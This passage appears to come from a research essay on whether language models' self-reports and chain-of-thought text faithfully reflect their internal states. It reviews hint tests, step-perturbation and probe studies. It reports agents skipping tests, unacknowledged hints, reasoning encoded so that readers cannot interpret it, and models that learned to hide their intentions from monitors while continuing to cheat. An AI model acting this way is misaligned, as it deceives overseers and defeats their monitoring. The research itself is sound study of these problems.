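Ordinary training produced models that did very well on natural values and mostly badly on replaced ones. They had learned to predict the neuron from its surroundings. Tang and colleagues then replaced values *during* training as well, and rewarded the model for reporting the new value. They minimised

L = w · L(natural) + (1 − w) · L(replaced) + β · KL

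where the first two terms measure the errors in the reports, w sets the balance between them, and the last term penalises changes to the model's ordinary predictions. This greatly improved the reports of replaced values without making those of natural values worse. The reports also held up better on unfamiliar kinds of text, where the old clues were less reliable.

The models could report only the neurons and layers they had been trained on. Tang and colleagues also concede that their models translate a state directly into a report, much as a probe does, so the models don't meet Lindsey's condition of metacognitive representation. But the experiment is a reason to be careful with any training that rewards a model for accurate self-description. For example, developers who reward a model for saying "I'm not sure" before wrong answers won't know what the phrase tracks unless they change the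 model's uncertainty while keeping the question the same.

Geiping trains models to answer questions about a different set of internal facts, which he compares to proprioception, the sense of where one's limbs are. Some models send each token through a few of many small networks, called experts, and he asks the model which expert ranked highest at a given layer for a given word. The text doesn't show which expert was chosen, and with 256 experts, a guess would rarely be right. He reports that models can learn to answer such questions without losing other abilities. He prefers these questions to ones about introspection because the states exist whether or not the model reports them, and researchers can check every answer.

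### From injected concepts to beliefs and desires

Researchers have tested models' reports about injected concepts and where they were injected, single neurons and experts, the weights behind choices the models were trained to make, and what the models are about to write. Few of these states are beliefs or desires. When Lindsey injects the vector for "bread", the model doesn't come to believe that there is bread on the table or to want any. A concept is at most part of the content of a belief or desire, so a model that correctly reports a thought about bread has not yet reported either.

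The closest test of belief used conflicting evidence about capitals, and the model did no better than a classifier that saw only two names. Atkinson and colleagues came closer to testing desire, since the hidden weights guided the model's choices and the model had never read a description of them. But the preferences belonged to Gregor Samsa and other characters, and the researchers had trained the model to choose on the characters' behalf. By contrast, an assistant that says "I want to help you" is describing itself, in words that both its training text and its post-training supplied.

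Researchers could adapt the same design to the assistant. They could train it to choose between tasks for itself, according to weights that no text mentions, and then ask what it prefers. They could then edit the state that guides its choices and check whether its reports change to match. To test reports of belief, they would need to edit only the model's attitude to the claim about Canberra, leave the prompt unchanged, and check whether the model says "I'm assuming" instead of "I believe".

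## Whether chain of thought reports the model's reasoning

A coding agent fixing a program may write in its chain of thought, "I want to finish quickly, so I'll skip the tests," and then skip them. A reader will naturally take the line as the agent's reason. Because the agent wrote it while working, without being asked what it wants, the line would be better evidence of a desire than an answer to a direct question, as long as chains of thought are faithful, meaning that they state what actually produced the answer or action.

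### Working memory and report

Reasoning text can be useful to a model without being a true account of how the model reached its answer. For example, a model asked for the perimeter of a right-angled triangle with shorter sides of 5 cm and 12 cm might write out Pythagoras's theorem, conclude that the third side is 13 cm, and add the three sides to get 30 cm. Writing down "13" helps the model because it can read the number back when it adds. This would be true even if the model had remembered that 5, 12 and 13 go together, and had written out the theorem only because worked solutions usually include it.

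Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues, in *State over Tokens* (2025), therefore suggest treating reasoning text as the state of a computation, meaning the information needed for the next step. This state can leave out most of the computation, and different computations can produce the same state. For example, a shopkeeper who interrupts a stock-take for lunch may write "47 tins" on a slip of paper. She can later continue from 47, but nobody can tell from the slip whether she counted the tins one by one, multiplied rows by columns or copied the number from a delivery note. If someone changed the slip to "74 tins", her total would be wrong. That would show that she used the slip, but not that it described how she had counted.

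Models do sometimes misdescribe their own computation. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, illustrate one kind of error with the same triangle. A model writes that the third side is 16 cm, then adds it in as 13 cm without mentioning a correction. They also discuss a study in which Anthropic researchers traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. The model partly calculated the sum and partly looked up an approximate total for two numbers of that size. When asked how it got the answer, it described adding the digits and carrying the one. Like the shoppers who explained their choice between identical stockings, it gave a standard explanation that left out part of the real cause.

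### The hint test

Researchers can't usually identify everything that caused a model's answer, so they introduce one cause themselves and check whether the chain of thought mentions it. They ask the model a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint that points to a wrong option. If the model switches to that option, they infer that the hint caused the switch and look for the hint in the chain of thought.

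faithfulness rate = switches whose reasoning mentions the hint / all switches to the hinted option

For example, if 30 answers out of 100 switch to the hinted option and the reasoning mentions the hint in 9 of those cases, the rate is 9 out of 30, or 30%. The other 70 answers don't count because there is no sign that the hint affected them. Some of the 30 might have switched without the hint, since a model can answer the same question differently from one run to the next. If 6 of them would have switched to the same option anyway, and the reasoning for those 6 doesn't mention the hint, then the hint caused only 24 switches and the rate is 9 out of 24, or 37.5%.

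Turpin and colleagues introduced tests of this kind in 2023. They gave models example questions whose correct answer was always in the same position, such as option B. According to Barez and colleagues, GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 then often chose that position for a new question, and accuracy fell by as much as 36%. The models' chains of thought never mentioned the pattern and gave other reasons for the chosen answer.

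Reasoning models, which developers train to write long chains of thought, only sometimes mention hints. In 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues tested two of these models with six kinds of hint. Young (2026) reports in *Lie to Me* that when a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time. When training led a model to exploit hints more often, the model mentioned them in less than 2% of cases.

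Young then ran a similar test on 12 reasoning models with public weights. The 498 questions came from MMLU, an exam covering 57 academic subjects, and GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. Hints led the models to switch answers 10,276 times, and the models acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of those cases. The rate ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and model size made little difference.

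DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% in Young's test, almost double its result in Chen's study, but this doesn't mean that models became more faithful in between. Young thinks the main reasons for the difference are that his hints were more explicit, his judge accepted more kinds of acknowledgement, and the company serving the model may have updated it. Within his study, where comparisons are safer, the newer DeepSeek model did better than the older one.

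Much also depends on what counts as acknowledging a hint. Young had Claude Sonnet 4 judge whether the reasoning relied on the hint to reach its answer. His second method accepted any text that matched phrases such as "the professor said" and passed the rest to a panel of three other models.

| Hint | Claude Sonnet 4 as judge | Phrase matching and panel |
|---|---|---|
| "You chose this answer in an earlier conversation" | 35.5% | 68.6% |
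| "A Stanford professor believes this is the answer" | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| An answer key in the question's metadata | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| "The automatic grader expects this answer" | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| An answer obtained through unauthorized access | 79.4% | 88.4% |

A model might write "The professor believes it's B, but let me check" and then argue for B without admitting that the professor's opinion influenced it. Phrase matching would count this as acknowledging the hint, while a judge looking for reliance on the hint might not. Young says the models' relative ranking is stable across the two methods, but Qwen3.5-27B ranks seventh by one and first by the other.

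The models also mentioned hints far more often in their chains of thought than in the answers that followed (87.5% against 28.6%, by a rough keyword count). Young calls this suppression, but some of it may have a simpler explanation. The prompt asked the model to select one option, and a short answer has little room for anything else.

Barez and colleagues note a warning by Zaman and Srivastava that hint tests can overstate unfaithfulness. A hint might lead a model to reconsider option B and accept an argument for it. The chain of thought would then state the argument correctly but omit the hint. Hint tests can also overstate faithfulness, because anyone reading the prompt could see the hint and guess that it mattered. Even a model that acknowledged every hint wouldn't establish that it can report causes that aren't visible in the text.

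### Changing a step and letting the model continue

Another way to test reasoning text is to alter it and see whether the answer changes. In 2023, Lanham and colleagues cut chains of thought short, inserted mistakes and paraphrased them. The effect on the answers varied widely between tasks.

Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, link this variation to difficulty. They took questions that a model had answered correctly in several steps, altered one step, deleted everything after it and had the model continue. They might change a 2 to a 7 in an arithmetic problem, or insert a confident claim that a wrong option was correct in other problems. The model could then ignore the altered step, openly correct it, or follow it to a wrong answer. The table gives the percentage of continuations in which the model followed the error.

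| Model | School mathematics | MMLU | Harder reasoning tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 3.9% | 22.3% | 40.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 12.4% | 62.8% | 65.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill 7B | 5.1% | 2.7% | 16.8% |

Gemma did best on school mathematics and worst on the harder tasks, where it followed its text most. Jia and Mu checked that the kinds of error they had inserted didn't fully explain this. A changed number led Gemma to a wrong answer 3.9% of the time in school mathematics but 64.5% of the time in harder arithmetic with many steps. The DeepSeek model, which had learned from a larger reasoning model, followed errors much less often than the other two models on MMLU and the harder tasks.

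The figures for the harder tasks are probably too high. Two people checked a random sample of Gemma's continuations and found that it followed the error in 24% of the harder tasks, compared with 44% according to the automatic labels. The order of the three kinds of task stayed the same, with 15% for MMLU and 0% for school mathematics.

Following an error may also have different causes. Within MMLU, Gemma followed the inserted error in only 7.5% of continuations about high-school psychology but in 53.7% of those about "global facts". A question about a fact needs little reasoning, so the model may have followed the inserted claim because it couldn't answer on its own, which would be closer to taking a hint than to relying on a calculation. The arithmetic results are better evidence that the model needs its text as working memory.

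Jia and Mu say they tested only whether the text determines the answer. A model may ignore a changed step even if its original text described its reasoning correctly, and it may follow the change even if the text gave a false account of how it reached that step.

### Text written after the answer is settled

In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) looked for the point in a chain of thought at which the answer is already settled. They trained a probe to predict a model's final choice from its activations up to any point in the text. They also interrupted the model to make it answer immediately, and had another model read the incomplete text and name the answer reached so far, if any.

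On MMLU questions, the probe could often predict the final answer from the beginning, long before the reader could find it in the text. On GPQA Diamond, the two improved together. Boppana and colleagues measured the difference between the rates at which the probe's and the reader's accuracy changed over the course of the text. A value near zero means that both improved at about the same rate. For DeepSeek-R1, the difference was 0.417 on MMLU and 0.012 on GPQA Diamond. For GPT-OSS 120B, it was 0.435 and 0.227, so even on hard questions the text lagged behind what the probe could predict from the activations.

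The researchers call this kind of text performative because the model keeps writing as if it were still deliberating. That label may be too harsh. A doctor who suspects measles as soon as she sees the rash may still seriously consider other possibilities, even if a colleague who knows her well could predict her diagnosis. Similarly, the probe predicts the model's answer, but this doesn't show that the model already believes it. However, if the checking mattered, stopping early should have made the models less accurate. When the researchers stopped them as soon as the probe was confident, accuracy stayed similar and the text was up to 80% shorter on MMLU and 30% shorter on GPQA Diamond.

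Some of the phrases that sound most staged were informative. Backtracking and sudden realisations occurred almost exclusively in responses where the probe's prediction also shifted a lot. A phrase like "Wait, that can't be right" is therefore some evidence that a model has not settled on an answer, though the phrases and the shifts did not consistently coincide.

Šekrst (2026), in *One Faithful Pass Over the Cuckoo's Nest*, compares reasoning text from strong models to a press release issued after the decision. Narrative theories of consciousness hold that conscious experience partly consists of a story that doesn't quite match the processes behind it. Šekrst points out that, oddly, making chains of thought perfectly faithful would remove the feature that might interest a narrative theorist.

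### Finding the steps that matter

Even when the text as a whole affects the answer, a reader may not be able to tell which lines do. Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, measured the importance of each step without altering anything. They had a model continue 50 times from just before the step and 50 times from just after it, and compared how often it reached its original answer. In symbols,

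A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

where s is the text so far and a is the next step. V(s) is the probability of reaching the original answer from s, and Q(s, a) is that probability once the model has also written a.

In one geometry problem, this probability did not change when the model wrote that it might have made an error in the problem setup. It rose from about 52% to about 94% when the model later wrote that its error might be in the coordinates of point A. Both statements read like self-checking, but only the second led the model to find a wrong sign.

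Steps of this kind were rare. In the smallest model tested, Qwen3 1.7B, only 1.8% of steps clearly changed the probability by more than ten percentage points. Other language models were poor at identifying these steps from the text. Training them for the task helped a good deal with responses that ended in a wrong answer, but for correct responses they still achieved only 10–20% of the highest score possible given the measurement noise.

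A step with no measurable effect can still be necessary. If a model evaluating a long logical expression always works out one sub-expression correctly, writing down that result doesn't change the expected answer, because the model would have written it anyway. The method finds the points where the outcome was still undecided. Du and colleagues used small models and mostly mathematics problems, so the proportion of such points may be quite different in a long coding task.

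### Whether the text reports how well a model knows something

In the hint test, the cause the model should report comes from outside it. Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?*, asks whether reasoning text reports an internal cause, the strength of the model's stored knowledge of a fact. His earlier work found that when a document contradicts something a model learned in training, the model is more likely to trust the document if the fact is obscure. A faithful chain of thought might therefore read, "I'm not sure about this person, so I'll go with the document."

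He gave eight models 200 factual questions, half about subjects with very many views on Wikipedia and half about subjects with very few. Each question came with a document that gave a false answer. In one condition, the model saw its own earlier answer and then a message from a user who had found a source contradicting that answer. In another, the prompt told the model to answer from its own knowledge and warned that the document might contain errors. In a third, the prompt told it to use only the document. In all three conditions, the model reasoned step by step, rated its confidence from 1 to 5 and then answered.

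In 71 cases, a model accepted the false answer in one of the first two conditions and rejected it in the other. One of these cases was a question about the occupation of Tsutomu Seki, whom the document described as a politician. Claude Sonnet 4.6 accepted this when the user presented the document as a new source, and rejected it when told to rely on its own knowledge. Both times it wrote that Seki was a Japanese astronomer who had discovered a comet and also taught the guitar, and rated its confidence at 4.

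Jeripity Venkata scored the similarity of such pairs of texts. Pairs with opposite answers averaged 0.784, pairs with the same answer 0.817, and texts about unrelated questions 0.140. He concludes that most of the text presents information the model has about the subject and changes little with the model's answer.

The similarity scores don't by themselves show that the text is unfaithful. The two conditions differed in which source the model was told to trust, but its knowledge of Seki was the same in both, so faithful accounts of that knowledge should be similar. Before comparing the texts, Jeripity Venkata also removed phrases such as "the document says" and "based on my knowledge", which a model would use to indicate which source it had followed. Two texts about the same astronomer will also score as similar even if they draw opposite conclusions from the same facts.

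The confidence ratings address the question more directly. For the obscure subjects, a model's confidence was unrelated to the number of Wikipedia views, but it was correlated with whether the model had known the fact beforehand. The correlation was 0.134, which accounts for about 2% of the variation in the ratings. Models that gave lower ratings were also more likely to accept the false document. So the ratings carry a little information about what a model knows, and they are related to what it does.

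The experiment can't establish that this is genuine introspective access, as he describes it. Some obscure facts are easier than others for every model, and an outsider who could judge which ones were easier might predict the ratings about as well. A simple classifier did so in the tests of belief about capitals. Each model also gave its rating after writing its reasoning, so it could have judged its confidence from how much it had managed to write about Seki.

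The models also differed a good deal. GPT-4o was the only one whose reasoning reliably changed with its answer. It tended to state specific facts when a user had brought up the contradicting source, and to admit that it was unsure when the prompt told it to use its own knowledge. Claude's confidence was unrelated to its decisions when all conditions were pooled. Jeripity Venkata thinks this is because Claude confidently followed documents it had been told to ignore. His explanation is doubtful, because on the obscure questions the correlation was strong (−0.587) in a set of responses that included those given under that instruction.

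To find out whether the text reports the strength of a memory, researchers would have to change that strength and nothing else. They could train copies of a model on a new fact 5, 50 or 500 times, show each copy the same false document, and see whether the use of phrases such as "I'm fairly sure" varies with the number of repetitions.

### Comparing the text with the activations

Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection*, compare a model's written reasoning with its activations as it writes. They use the Jacobian lens, which lists the words an activation makes a model more likely to produce. They divide each chain of thought into stages, apply the lens in every layer at each stage, and represent the written words in the same terms. On one set of questions, the text and the activations followed more similar paths in chains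 of thought labelled faithful than in those labelled unfaithful, mainly near the end.

They also trained a classifier to detect unfaithful reasoning from the internal paths. Its accuracy was 0.749 for Qwen3 and 0.737 for Llama 3.1, averaged over faithful and unfaithful examples so that guessing scores 0.5. The best other methods reached 0.655 and 0.644. For Qwen3, a language model that only read the text averaged about 0.58, which fits Du and colleagues' finding that readers miss much of what matters.

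This tests faithfulness better than looking for a single planted hint, because it compares the text with the model's processing throughout. The comparison is still crude. Wang and colleagues represent the text by how often each word occurs, so "the door is locked, not open" and "the door is open, not locked" would look identical. The classifier also learned from labeled examples, so if clumsy reasoning was labeled unfaithful in those examples, the classifier will label it that way too.

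### When a model cannot do without the text

Barez and colleagues argue against treating a chain of thought as an explanation of a model's answer without further checks. They want the steps to be relevant to the answer, the answer to depend on the steps, and the text to disclose every critical cause, though not every computation. They also expect the reasoning to be sound, unless the model really does reason badly. They surveyed 1,000 recent papers on chain of thought and estimate that 21.7% relied on it as an account of a model's reasoning to support a central claim.

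Other researchers are more optimistic about hard tasks. Du and colleagues cite *When Chain of Thought is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors* (Emmons and colleagues, 2025) for the view that reasoning text tends to be faithful when the model needs it to perform well. A model that can't do a long calculation in its activations alone has to write down the intermediate results. If it wrote down false ones to mislead a reader, it would also have to read those back as it continued the calculation.

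The evidence from hint tests doesn't count strongly against this view, because following a hint takes no long calculation. Du and colleagues showed this with questions about whether someone had behaved badly. Without a hint, 58% of a small model's responses contained at least one step that clearly changed the probability of its answer, compared with only 15% when it was given a hint. The hint largely settled the answer in advance, so the text that the model wrote afterwards made little difference. Boppana and colleagues' results on easy and hard questions support the same conclusion, as do Jia and Mu's.

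The two positions can therefore be combined. Barez and colleagues are right that a chain of thought may omit a critical cause, and Emmons and colleagues may be right that it can't easily omit a critical calculation. If a model can't reach its answer without the text, the answer depends on the text, which is one of the conditions that Barez and colleagues set, but the text may still be incomplete. Similarly, an accountant who prepares a complicated set of false invoices has to write down the sums, but she can leave out why she wants the money.

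Models might also write down what they need in a form that readers misunderstand. Young cites work by Roger and Greenblatt showing that language models can encode reasoning in text in ways human readers can't interpret. So the argument from necessity is strongest for models that developers haven't trained, directly or indirectly, to make their reasoning look a certain way.

### What "I want to finish quickly" supports

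When a coding agent writes "I want to finish quickly", the line becomes part of the text it works from and probably makes further shortcuts more likely. Du and colleagues' method could check this. If the agent skipped the tests in 40 of 100 continuations from just before the line and in 80 of 100 from just after it, writing the line would have doubled the rate and so helped to cause the behaviour it seems to explain.

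But this result wouldn't show that a desire to finish quickly had caused the sentence. Programmers often write such things when they skip tests, and a model trained on their writing could produce the line because it fits what usually comes next. The prompt may also have told the agent to be quick, in which case the line may only restate that instruction.

Researchers could stop the agent from writing that line or anything equivalent and see whether it still skips the tests. If it then ran them, the line itself would have been causing the skipping. If it skipped them just as often, they would have to look for another cause in the activations before the line. If removing a pattern there stopped both the line and the skipping, that would be good evidence that the line reported a state that was guiding the agent. To call that state a desire, they would also want to see it guide the agent in other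 tasks, for example by leading it to choose the shorter of two jobs.

The absence of such a line is much weaker evidence. An agent can act on a preference for speed without writing it down, and the hint tests show how often models leave out something that changed their answer. Training can make this worse. Šekrst describes a study by Baker and colleagues in which models under too much pressure to produce acceptable reasoning learned to hide their intentions while continuing to cheat. If developers penalised an agent for writing "I want to finish quickly", it might skip the tests and write that the change is too small to need any.
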